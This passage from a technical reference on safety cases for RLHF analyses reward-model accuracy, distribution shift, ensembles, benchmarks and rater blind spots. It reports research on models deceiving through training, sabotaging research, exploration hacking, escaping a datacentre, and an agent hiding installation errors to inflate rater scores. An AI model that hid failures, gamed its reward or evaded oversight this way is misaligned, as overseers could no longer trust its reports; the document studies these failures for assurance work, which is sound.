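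C3 can fail even when C1 and C2 hold. Suppose every dangerous reply in the test set mentions ammonia by name, and the reward model gives them all low scores. During training, the policy starts to recommend bleach with "a splash of glass cleaner". Some glass cleaners contain ammonia, but the reward model gives this advice a high score because no dangerous reply in its training data contained that phrase. C4 is then false if the budget is large enough for the advice to become common. C5 is false if the developer monitors the run with an AI grader trained on the same comparisons, since the grader may miss the danger for the same reason.

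The test result from the earlier example, 85% agreement with labellers, is evidence only for C2. Even for C2 it is incomplete, because the disagreements could include most of the dangerous replies.

Without the side claim, the decomposition would look more complete than it is. The side claim covers, among other things, how the assistant behaves before training. If the March assistant already gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 replies, training has to cut that rate by a factor of ten, and an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee that a run of this length will be enough. The developer therefore needs to measure the reference policy's rate before the run begins.

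### Keeping the reward accurate or keeping the policy close

C3 and C4 are partly alternatives. A policy could safely reach any situation if the reward model stayed accurate there, and a reward model that made serious errors in unfamiliar situations would do little harm if the policy never reached them.

The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. Let $u$ be the share of the trained policy's replies that are unlike anything on which the developer tested the reward model. Let $h_{\text{old}}$ be the rate of harm among the familiar replies and $h_{\text{new}}$ the rate among the unfamiliar ones. The overall rate is

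$$h = (1-u)\,h_{\text{old}} + u\,h_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the limit is 1 harmful reply in 10,000 and familiar replies are harmful at half that rate. If 1 in 100 unfamiliar replies is harmful, the developer can meet the limit only by keeping $u$ below about 0.5%, so the case depends on C4. If half of all replies are unfamiliar, the case depends on C3, because the developer has to show that the reward model is good enough to keep harmful replies to at most 1.5 in 10,000 unfamiliar ones.

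Neither C3 nor C4 can fully replace the other. Setting $u$ to zero satisfies C4, but it leaves the policy roughly where it started and doesn't address harm among the familiar replies, which depends on C1 and C2. Relying on C3 alone would mean justifying trust in the reward model on every reply that any amount of training might produce. The budget determines how wide a range of replies C3 must cover. With a small budget, the developer can limit testing of the reward model to replies fairly close to those of the reference policy.

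### Three published arguments about training

Several published arguments address part of this topic. None uses C0 to C5, so the comparisons here are also this reference's own.

The earliest comes from safety engineering. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out a GSN argument for systems that go on learning while they operate. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe, in a context that defines "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. The strategy is to argue over "system reconfiguration", meaning the changes that the system makes to its own behaviour. It leads to four goals:

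- The system is in a safe configuration.
- When it changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a cost, it introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
- If it cannot change safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The choice of reward and cost mechanisms affects the first two goals. If the mechanism is too protective, the system learns little of value, and if it is too liberal, the risk rises. Bragg and Habli describe a similar dilemma with constraints on learning, because a system that can never do anything wrong may not learn what the safest action is. They suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation, though the simulation may differ from the real environment. They also want "leading indicators", which warn that the system is drifting towards an unsafe state before an accident happens.

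All four goals are undeveloped, so this is a plan for an argument. It is strongest on what to do when learning goes wrong, the subject of C0's final clause, and has much less on whether the reward is right. Bragg and Habli ask whose values a system should embody, but they treat the reward as something engineers select and include no claim about the accuracy of a reward learned from judgements.

In 2024, Anthropic published three hypothetical sketches of safety cases for models capable enough to sabotage the tests meant to check them. The post describes them as preliminary and does not present any of them as a commitment or a plan. The third sketch, "Incentives Analysis", is about a model that monitors or grades other AI systems. The imagined developer wants to show that RLHF did not make this model strategically deceptive, meaning inclined to create false beliefs because of the effects those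 beliefs will have.

In the imagined experiment, the developer gives the model a reasoning scratchpad that the reward model never sees. The developer uses prompting and some extra training to make the model deceptive in 10% to 90% of samples, so that there are plenty of both kinds to compare. A weaker, trusted model sorts the scratchpads into deceptive and non-deceptive. The developer then compares the rewards of the two groups, and in the sketch the non-deceptive samples earn more.

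However, a rare kind of deception could score higher than honest replies even if deceptive replies score lower on average. For example, honest replies might average 1.5 and deceptive ones 1.0, while the rare kind scores 3. With β = 0.5, the exact solution to the training problem would multiply the odds of that kind against a typical honest reply by $e^{(3-1.5)/0.5}$, or about 20. In the sketch, the developer addresses this by sorting the scratchpads into clusters and checking that no deceptive cluster scores higher than the average honest one. The developer then runs the RLHF training and confirms that deception becomes steadily rarer.

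This argument requires only that the reward model not reward one named behaviour, so the reward model can be wrong about other things. Anthropic notes that a developer could substitute another behaviour. But the argument rests on large assumptions: that the pretrained model is not already coherently deceptive, that any environment that rewards hidden deceptive reasoning also rewards it on the scratchpad, and that any change that makes the model more deceptive in deployment also shows up during training. Anthropic calls these plausible but not watertight, and adds that the scratchpad may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. The sketch also allows for a model that is deceptive 1% of the time before training and stays that way, so a full case would have to show that 1% is acceptable.

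The most detailed of the three is by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a judge picks the winner, and the reward follows the verdict. The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgement, so this is a learned reward. The argument, written in CAE, has four key claims:

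1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do noticeably better by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, written $\varepsilon'$.
3. In deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, $\varepsilon$.
4. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

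The second claim is hard to support because debate is meant to train systems on questions whose answers people can't check. Buhl and colleagues rely on a hypothetical procedure, M, that would work through every argument and counterargument and put each line of reasoning to the simulated judge. M would take far too much computation to run. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are mostly true.

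That last step depends on good human input, and the sketch's requirements here are nearly the same as C1 and C2. Systematic error must be limited both in the people whose judgement the model simulates and in the simulation. Random mistakes matter less because they should average out over training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people's judgement in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where the right answer is known, but add the defeater that success there may not carry over to other subjects. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

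The fourth claim shows how a developer might arrive at a tolerable rate of bad actions. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. If the agent takes 2,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, the expected number of bad actions is two. (These figures are invented.) A case could then rest on threat modelling showing that effective sabotage would take many more. This reasoning fails if the agent becomes more capable and needs fewer bad actions, or if it coordinates across resets. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

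The table sets the three arguments against the five supporting claims.

| Claim | Bragg and Habli | Anthropic | Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: sound judgements | An open question about whose values to use | Not needed, if the reward doesn't favour deception | Limited systematic error in human judgement |
| C2: accuracy on tested data | No equivalent | Direct comparison of scores for honest and deceptive samples | Limited systematic error in the simulated judge |
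| C3: accuracy that carries over | No equivalent | Deception becomes rarer throughout the run | Answers are mostly correct at equilibrium |
| C4: limited optimisation | Constraints on learning | No equivalent | No equivalent, since training must converge |
| C5: valid evidence, timely warning | Leading indicators and a fail-safe state | A scratchpad that the reward never touches | Continued training during deployment |

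The most important disagreement is over C4. A developer who relies on C4 stops early because the reward may be wrong further out. In the debate sketch, stopping early is dangerous because the guarantee of honesty holds only near the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry especially about *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They admit that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably, and that more exploration may not help if the reward function is bad. Their case therefore depends almost entirely on the reward being right under the strongest optimisation, which is the most demanding form of C3. A developer who can't prove this has good reason to keep a budget.

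### Hazards first or training first

Safety engineers and alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) disagree about where such an argument should begin. Feakins and colleagues, writing from the safety-engineering side, say it should begin with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They say a developer should identify the hazards, assess the probability and severity of harm from each, reduce the risks, and record those that remain before assembling the safety case. This work starts before anyone builds the system and continues until it goes out of service.

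They object that safety cases for frontier AI tend to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. They contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also object to separate safety cases for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This second criticism applies to C0, which covers a single run. A developer who establishes C0 still has to connect it to a case for the product people will use.

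Feakins and colleagues' second complaint is that Clymer and colleagues' framework is limited to catastrophes, defined in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal can do harm well below that level. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could reinforce biases or cause psychological harm without meeting the definition. This matters a great deal for learned rewards, whose everyday failures are mostly of this smaller kind. Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example slightly weakens the complaint, since its top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact".

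Their discussion of weapons knowledge is more useful here. They describe RLHF as one way to reduce the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon, then note that the person responsible might accept more sycophancy in exchange. Training on a learned reward therefore guards against one hazard but creates another, and a developer who looked only at the reward model's accuracy could easily miss this.

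*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also works from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli also co-wrote Bragg's paper and the critique by Feakins, so these works represent one school, centred on the University of York, more than several independent verdicts.

Alignment researchers start with the model and its training because they doubt that testing alone can show a model is safe. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Pfau (2025) argues that test sets can't cover every case in advance and that a full mathematical proof of good behaviour looks infeasible. As a middle option, he proposes designing training so that a model that has converged on its objective must have some safety property, then collecting evidence that it has converged.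 The models in Anthropic's scenario strengthen his point, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

The approach also helps organise research. Pfau wants to break the top-level claim into precise sub-problems, such as preventing exploration hacking, that many groups can work on in parallel. Researchers can then treat a gap in the argument as a project, whereas a company deciding this month whether to start a training run would have to treat the same gap as a reason not to start.

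Hazard analysis is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because it depends on knowing how people will use a system. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) acknowledge that developing such models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods. They build on the BIG argument in response, so they see this as a reason to extend the methods rather than abandon them.

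The two sides overlap more than the dispute suggests. Buhl and colleagues specify the deployment setting before they describe the training, and divide the possible harms into research sabotage, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. Conversely, one of the two hazardous events in Feakins and colleagues' example is deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

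The developer needs to do the hazard analysis for C0 first in order to fill in "harmful behaviour" and "a stated rate". At a million replies a day, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow up to 100 pieces of dangerous cleaning advice daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would follow the advice, how badly it would hurt them, and whether a filter would catch it first. British safety regulation also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, a test that Feakins and colleagues recommend for frontier AI. Under this test, a developer who could cheaply halve the rate should do so even after meeting the limit.

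Hazard analysis is much less help with C3. An analyst would surely list toxic gas among the dangers of cleaning advice, but would be unlikely to predict that the policy would learn to score well by bringing up glass cleaner. The developer can find this out only by examining how the reward model scores the replies that training produces.

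## Distribution shift: does the reward model stay accurate on what the policy learns to produce?

The glass-cleaner reply is a case of *distribution shift*. The developer measured the reward model's accuracy on one collection of replies, but training led the policy to produce a different collection. In the assurance case, the possibility of such a shift is an undercutting defeater for the step from C2 (accuracy on tested data) to C3 (accuracy that carries over).

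A developer might try to answer the defeater with a good benchmark score, several reward models instead of one, deliberately pessimistic rewards, or fresh labels on the policy's own replies. Most researchers who study these methods are not writing assurance cases, so the judgements here about what each method discharges are this report's own.

### How a tiny error becomes a large loss

Suppose a reply to a cleaning question deserves a reward of 0 if it would injure someone and 0.8 if it is sensible. The developer collects 1,000 replies from the reference policy, and the reward model scores 999 of them exactly right. The last one recommends mixing bleach with glass cleaner, and the reward model gives it 1 instead of 0. The mean error is 0.001.

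Training favours the reply with the highest score. If the policy ends up giving the glass-cleaner advice every time, the learned reward rises from 0.8 to 1 while the true reward falls to 0. The reward model has not changed, but it now overrates every reply by 1, so its mean error is 1, a thousand times what the developer measured. A KL budget of 10, as in the earlier version of C0, would not rule this out, because always writing a one-in-a-thousand reply gives a divergence of only about 6.9.

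What the test data lack here is *coverage*. Data cover a policy if everything the policy often writes also turns up reasonably often in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a strict version called global coverage. Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ in the data. Global coverage requires some constant $C$ such that

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

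The mean error on the policy's replies is then at most $C$ times the mean error on the data. In the cleaning example, $C$ is 1,000 and the error grows by exactly that factor.

According to *The Importance of Online Data*, methods that train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, need data with global coverage. Reinforcement learning can work with less coverage if it limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, because the data then have to cover only the policies within that limit.

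Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy may not keep the reward model accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly, so its best fit to the starting policy's replies differs from its best fit to later ones. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, that reward model falls behind the best available one as training continues. A developer therefore cannot answer the defeater by doubling the size of the same held-out test.

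### When a data distribution is safe

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas Fluri and five colleagues, examines which data distributions make this failure impossible. Fluri summarises the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong. The analysis requires three definitions.

*Training error* is the average gap between the learned reward $\hat R$ and the true reward $R$ over the data distribution $D$, as a share of the range of $R$. The reward model passes if

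$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right] \le \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the situation (for a language model, the prompt) and $a$ is the action (the reply).

*Regret* measures how much true reward a policy gives up. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, with later rewards counting for less, then

$$\text{Reg}_R(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')-\min_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')}$$

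Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. In the cleaning example, the training error is about 0.001 and the regret is 1.

For a chosen $\epsilon$ and regret limit $L$, a data distribution is *safe* if every reward model that passes the error test leads to a policy with regret below $L$. This assumes that training finds a policy that maximises the learned reward minus any penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

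The first result is encouraging because it shows that, without a penalty, a data distribution that gives every possible reply positive probability is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. As the error shrinks towards zero, the reward model must become accurate on every reply, so the policy that maximises its reward eventually becomes a good one.

The guarantee that Fluri and colleagues derive requires a very small $\epsilon$, because the limit on $\epsilon$ is proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the data. For a single prompt and a single reply, the condition reduces to $\epsilon < 0.71 \times \min D \times L$. If the rarest reply makes up one in a billion of the data and the developer tolerates a regret $L$ of 0.1, the error $\epsilon$ must be below 7 in 100 billion. A language model can produce replies far rarer than one in a billion. A better proof would not loosen the limit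 much, since the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

In practice, a developer fixes $\epsilon$ first and trains until the reward model meets it. The data distribution is then unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and all its behaviour makes up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data. A reward model could overrate that behaviour, be right about everything else, and still meet $\epsilon$. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model penalises harmful answers in ordinary prose but was trained on hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could score such answers highly with almost no increase in training error.

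Better data cannot always fix this. Suppose at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies have no behaviour in common, such as 1,000 separate styles of harmful answer when $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so in any data distribution at least one style makes up no more than 0.001 of the data, which makes every distribution unsafe.

Adding a penalty does not remove the risk, though there is again a positive result. If the data cover everything, the reference policy is not already optimal under the penalty, and the error is small enough, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. But the data can still be unsafe if bad behaviour is rare enough, although it has to be rarer than without the penalty, by a factor that depends on the penalty and the task. For standard RLHF with a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad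 reply that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible replies.

The KL penalty rises only slowly as replies become rarer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the one-in-a-million nonsense string from earlier needed an advantage of about 1.4 points to overcome the penalty, and a one-in-a-trillion reply would need 2.8. The required error is twice as large but affects a millionth as many replies, so it adds far less to the average error.

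### How far the worst case applies

These results depend heavily on a definition of safety that covers every reward model that could pass the test. If even one of them misleads the policy, the data counts as unsafe, even if no actual training procedure would produce that model. Fluri acknowledges this, notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes systems. Whether this mechanism explains the failures of deployed chatbots is still unknown.

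*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect better than the worst case. Fluri's definition assumes that training reaches the optimum, whereas this paper studies the path that training takes under policy gradient, the family of methods developers normally use. In these methods, each reply influences the policy in proportion to its current probability. A reply that the policy almost never writes therefore has almost no influence, even if the reward model badly overrates it.

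They prove that two policies, one trained on the true reward and one on a reward with errors only on a set of improbable replies, stay within a distance $\delta$ of each other up to time $T$, provided the starting probability of that set is at most

$$\frac{2\,\delta}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ reflects the scale of the model's internal features. Because of the exponential, this reassurance does not last long. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the overrated replies can start at about one in a million at most if $T$ is 1, but only about one in 24 billion if $T$ is 2. The proof also covers only a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

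Fluri's theorem shows that low held-out error does not imply low regret without a further premise about the reward model or the training. It doesn't show that C3 is false in any particular run. The result of Shang and colleagues suggests one possible premise, that the run is too short for rare errors to matter. That premise belongs to C4, and it doesn't cover errors on replies that the policy already writes fairly often.

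### What a benchmark score predicts

Reward benchmarks are public sets of prompts and ranked replies that developers use to compare reward models. A high score is easy to obtain, but it may not support C3, even though the replies come from many different models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the measured accuracy may be misleading if the benchmark differs substantially from the training prompts and the current policy's replies.

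Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, with downstream performance. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and in most sections the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four. They first tested *best-of-n sampling*, where a model writes several replies and the reward model selects one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 replies, the correlation between benchmark score and downstream performance was 0.87.

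Malik and colleagues then trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different base-model lineages, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. This happened even with some of the top-scoring reward models. They conclude that a good score is a prerequisite for RLHF but "not sufficient".

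Distribution shift probably explains part of the contrast. Choosing the best of 16 replies gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of at most about 1.8, and that policy wrote every candidate. Reinforcement learning can produce a much larger divergence.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that benchmark scores correlate only weakly with downstream results. Its own benchmark has rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two rivals have correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Shang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to benchmarks treating every wrong ranking as equally harmful. A mistake about replies the policy never writes counts as much as one about replies it writes constantly. Some mistakes even help, because a low score for a mediocre reply can stop the policy from settling there instead of finding a better one. When Shang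 and colleagues weighted errors by their likely harm, the scores usually predicted RLHF results better, though the correlation could still be weak.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, both language models that write out a reason before choosing between replies. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward models' ordinary accuracy did not indicate which run would fail, but the soundness of their reasons did.

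| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Right choice, unsound reason: Qwen3-14B | Right choice, unsound reason: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct choices for which the model's reason did not match a reference explanation. In one illustration, a user says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. The benchmark counts this as a success, but in training the reward model would reward a policy for adding bullet points to unkind replies.

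This comparison covers only two reward models, and another AI system, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. A model's written reason also may not be what drove its choice. Still, the example shows that near-identical scores can precede opposite outcomes. A poor benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a good score does not weaken the defeater.

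### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores. This *ensemble* helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models score the glass-cleaner reply at 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3, well below the 0.8 for a sensible reply, so the policy gains nothing from the first model's mistake.

A pessimistic reward also marks down replies on which the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the plain mean with two pessimistic rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, which is 0.1 here. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, giving about 0.24 if the multiple is 0.5.

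They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the plain mean of the five models' scores did lead to overoptimisation with the wrong labels. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which considerably reduced performance.

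That is a strong result, but it holds only for mistakes that the ensemble members do not share. If all five score the glass-cleaner reply at 1, the mean and minimum are both 1 and the variance is 0.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such shared mistakes using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out data, the 25 had almost the same accuracy, which for one size on a dialogue task averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new replies was best, and disagreement grew as reinforcement learning proceeded.

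Ensembles benefited from this diversity, especially when their members had different pretraining. On a summarisation task, replies chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's replies 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The members of Coste's ensembles shared their pretraining.

However, all the reward models in the ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were in list format. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's replies were. Summaries doubled in length on one task, while on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same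 wrong direction. When this happens, the models disagree little, so the developer can't rely on disagreement to detect the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's scores alone cannot show whether all its models share the same error. If five models all give a reply 1, they may be right, or the reply may deserve 0 and they are all wrong by 1. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs an outside check or a further assumption to tell them apart.

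Adding members has limited value for the same reason. If $J$ models have equally variable errors with average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the ensemble's error, as a share of one model's, is

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho$$

If reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6 of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, four judges were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

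Scoring answers pessimistically didn't help the ensemble much in their experiments either. Five judges each scored 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The lowest-score and uncertainty-penalised rules both selected a correct answer for 13 of 120 test problems, and the mean did so for 12, a difference well within chance. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so this is weak evidence about stronger systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit in training. Using several evaluators made the reward curve smoother, but eventually the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

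It makes sense for an assurance case to split the defeater in two. The first part is that the policy may exploit a flaw that one reward model has and the others lack. A diverse ensemble does much to resolve this doubt. The second part is that all the reward models may share a flaw, and training more models on the same comparisons will not resolve that.

### Fresh labels and the race to keep up

The most direct answer is to pause training, sample replies from the current policy, and ask people to judge them. This gives the developer evidence about the replies that C3 covers. If the reward model is wrong about them, the developer can retrain it on the new judgements before continuing.

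Theory supports collecting new preference data on the policy's replies during training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that replies from intermediate policies should often cover the final policy much better than the original data do. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that preference data closer to the policy's own replies can reduce the distribution shift, but gives no rule for how many labels to collect.

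The number of labels matters because the developer needs a new batch as training changes the policy. At a dollar per judgement, labelling the 30,000 random replies needed to support the cleaning assistant's limit would cost $30,000 per check, or $600,000 for twenty checks. The developer could find problems sooner by examining only the highest-scoring replies, since training makes replies like these more common, but that sample would give a biased estimate of the overall rate. New labels also won't correct the old mistake if the labellers don't know that glass cleaner can contain ammonia.

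C0 refers to one reward model, so a developer who retrains it during the run must either renew the evidence for C2 and C3 after each update or restate C0 as a claim about the whole cycle of training and relabelling.

In a forum exchange about vulnerable machine-learning systems, researchers disagreed over whether repeated rounds of human feedback can keep the reward model accurate enough as the policy changes. One side accepts that any fixed reward model will break under enough optimisation but thinks this matters little, because nobody has to optimise that hard against a fixed one. Each round of feedback makes it safe to optimise a bit further. The final product is the policy, so the reward model only has to steer it well enough until the next round. On this view, a weak reward model mainly means that training needs more human labels. Failures would show up early as poor performance, and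 companies would have a commercial reason to fix them.

The other side agrees with the principle but doubts that developers can collect labels fast enough. They argue that RLHF has so far mostly brought out abilities that language models already had, which takes relatively little training. Teaching a model to do something better than any human would take many more steps, and the policy could find the reward model's flaws before the next labels arrived. Developers also find online data collection a nuisance and tend to do as little of it as they can. The optimists reply that a model may need to be smarter than people to imitate them well, in which case bringing out its existing abilities could achieve a lot.

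The doubters and the optimists also disagree about what happens after a mistake. The doubters worry that if the policy earns reward for bad behaviour even briefly, later corrections might teach it to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. The optimists think hacking a reward model mostly produces useless output, which is a drawback but hardly a danger. The mistake is more serious under C0, because C0's limit covers ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. A policy that confidently recommends toxic mixtures is dangerous even if it hides nothing.

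The doubters' proposed remedy is to train the policy against the current reward model, collect human judgements of its replies, and update the reward model. The developer then returns the policy to its last checkpoint and retrains it with the updated reward model, moving on only when reviewers approve of the new replies. This discards the policy that learned to recommend glass cleaner, instead of trying to train the habit out of it. The method needs many more labels and much repeated computation, and it can still miss a reply too rare to appear in the reviewers' sample. But it tests C3 on the replies that the reward model actually encourages, which neither a benchmark nor an ensemble can do.

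## Evaluator blind spots: do the judgements behind the reward track what matters?

Retraining a policy until reviewers approve of its replies works only if the reviewers can tell good replies from bad ones. Even a reward model that matched their judgements perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. C1, the claim that these judgements are sound, can fail in three ways. The wording of these defeaters is original to this reference.

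```
C1 (sound judgements): The judges behind the reward reliably prefer
    harmless replies to harmful ones.
    Hidden harm (rebutting): Unless the harm lies in something that the
        judges do not see.
    Unchecked harm (rebutting): Unless the judges see the harmful part but
        cannot recognise it with the time and knowledge they have.
    Preferred harm (rebutting): Unless the judges could recognise the harm
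        but favour the reply anyway, for example because it is agreeable.
```

Suppose the cleaning assistant can look up product labels, and it tells a user that it checked the glass cleaner's ingredients when the lookup had failed. A rater who reads only the reply can't tell, so the harm is hidden. If the reply openly recommends bleach with ammonia and the rater doesn't know that they react, the harm is unchecked. If the user has said they've mixed the two for years, a rater may choose the reply that agrees with the user over the one that corrects them, which is preferred harm.

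More labels of the same kind make all of these worse, because they remove random noise but leave the errors that most raters share. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the dangerous reply to the safe one. A majority vote of five raters picks the dangerous reply 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 raters picks it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on an unlimited number of such comparisons scores the dangerous reply about 0.4 points higher, since $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the training problem multiplies the odds of that reply by about 58.

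### An agent that hides its error message

Most theory about RLHF assumes that raters see everything the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens under *partial observability*, where raters see only part of it. An agent's run is a sequence of states $s$, and the rater sees observations $o(s)$, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief $B$ about which run took place. If $G(s)$ is the true return of a run, meaning its total reward, then a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns, up to a constant,

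$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

This is the return that the rater expects after seeing the log. The result assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure loses 6, because people dislike having failures hidden. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time.

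The rater sees a log that confirms the drivers were installed and doesn't mention CUDA. The agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A log with a visible CUDA error is worth −4, so the rater prefers the log that doesn't mention CUDA.

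| After installing the drivers, the agent | Average true return | Average return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if its runs look better to the rater and the rater overestimates them by more on average. Here the rater overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and never overestimates the reference policy, which logs its errors.

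A more suspicious rater would fix this example, because the silent log would look worse than the visible error if the rater gave the hidden failure a probability above 5/6. But too much suspicion can also distort the reward. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so that the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the correct decision to stop at −4.4. Training then favours an agent that attempts the installation and logs the likely failure to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the agent gives up true reward so that the rater will underestimate it less. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the optimal policy but performs worse, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

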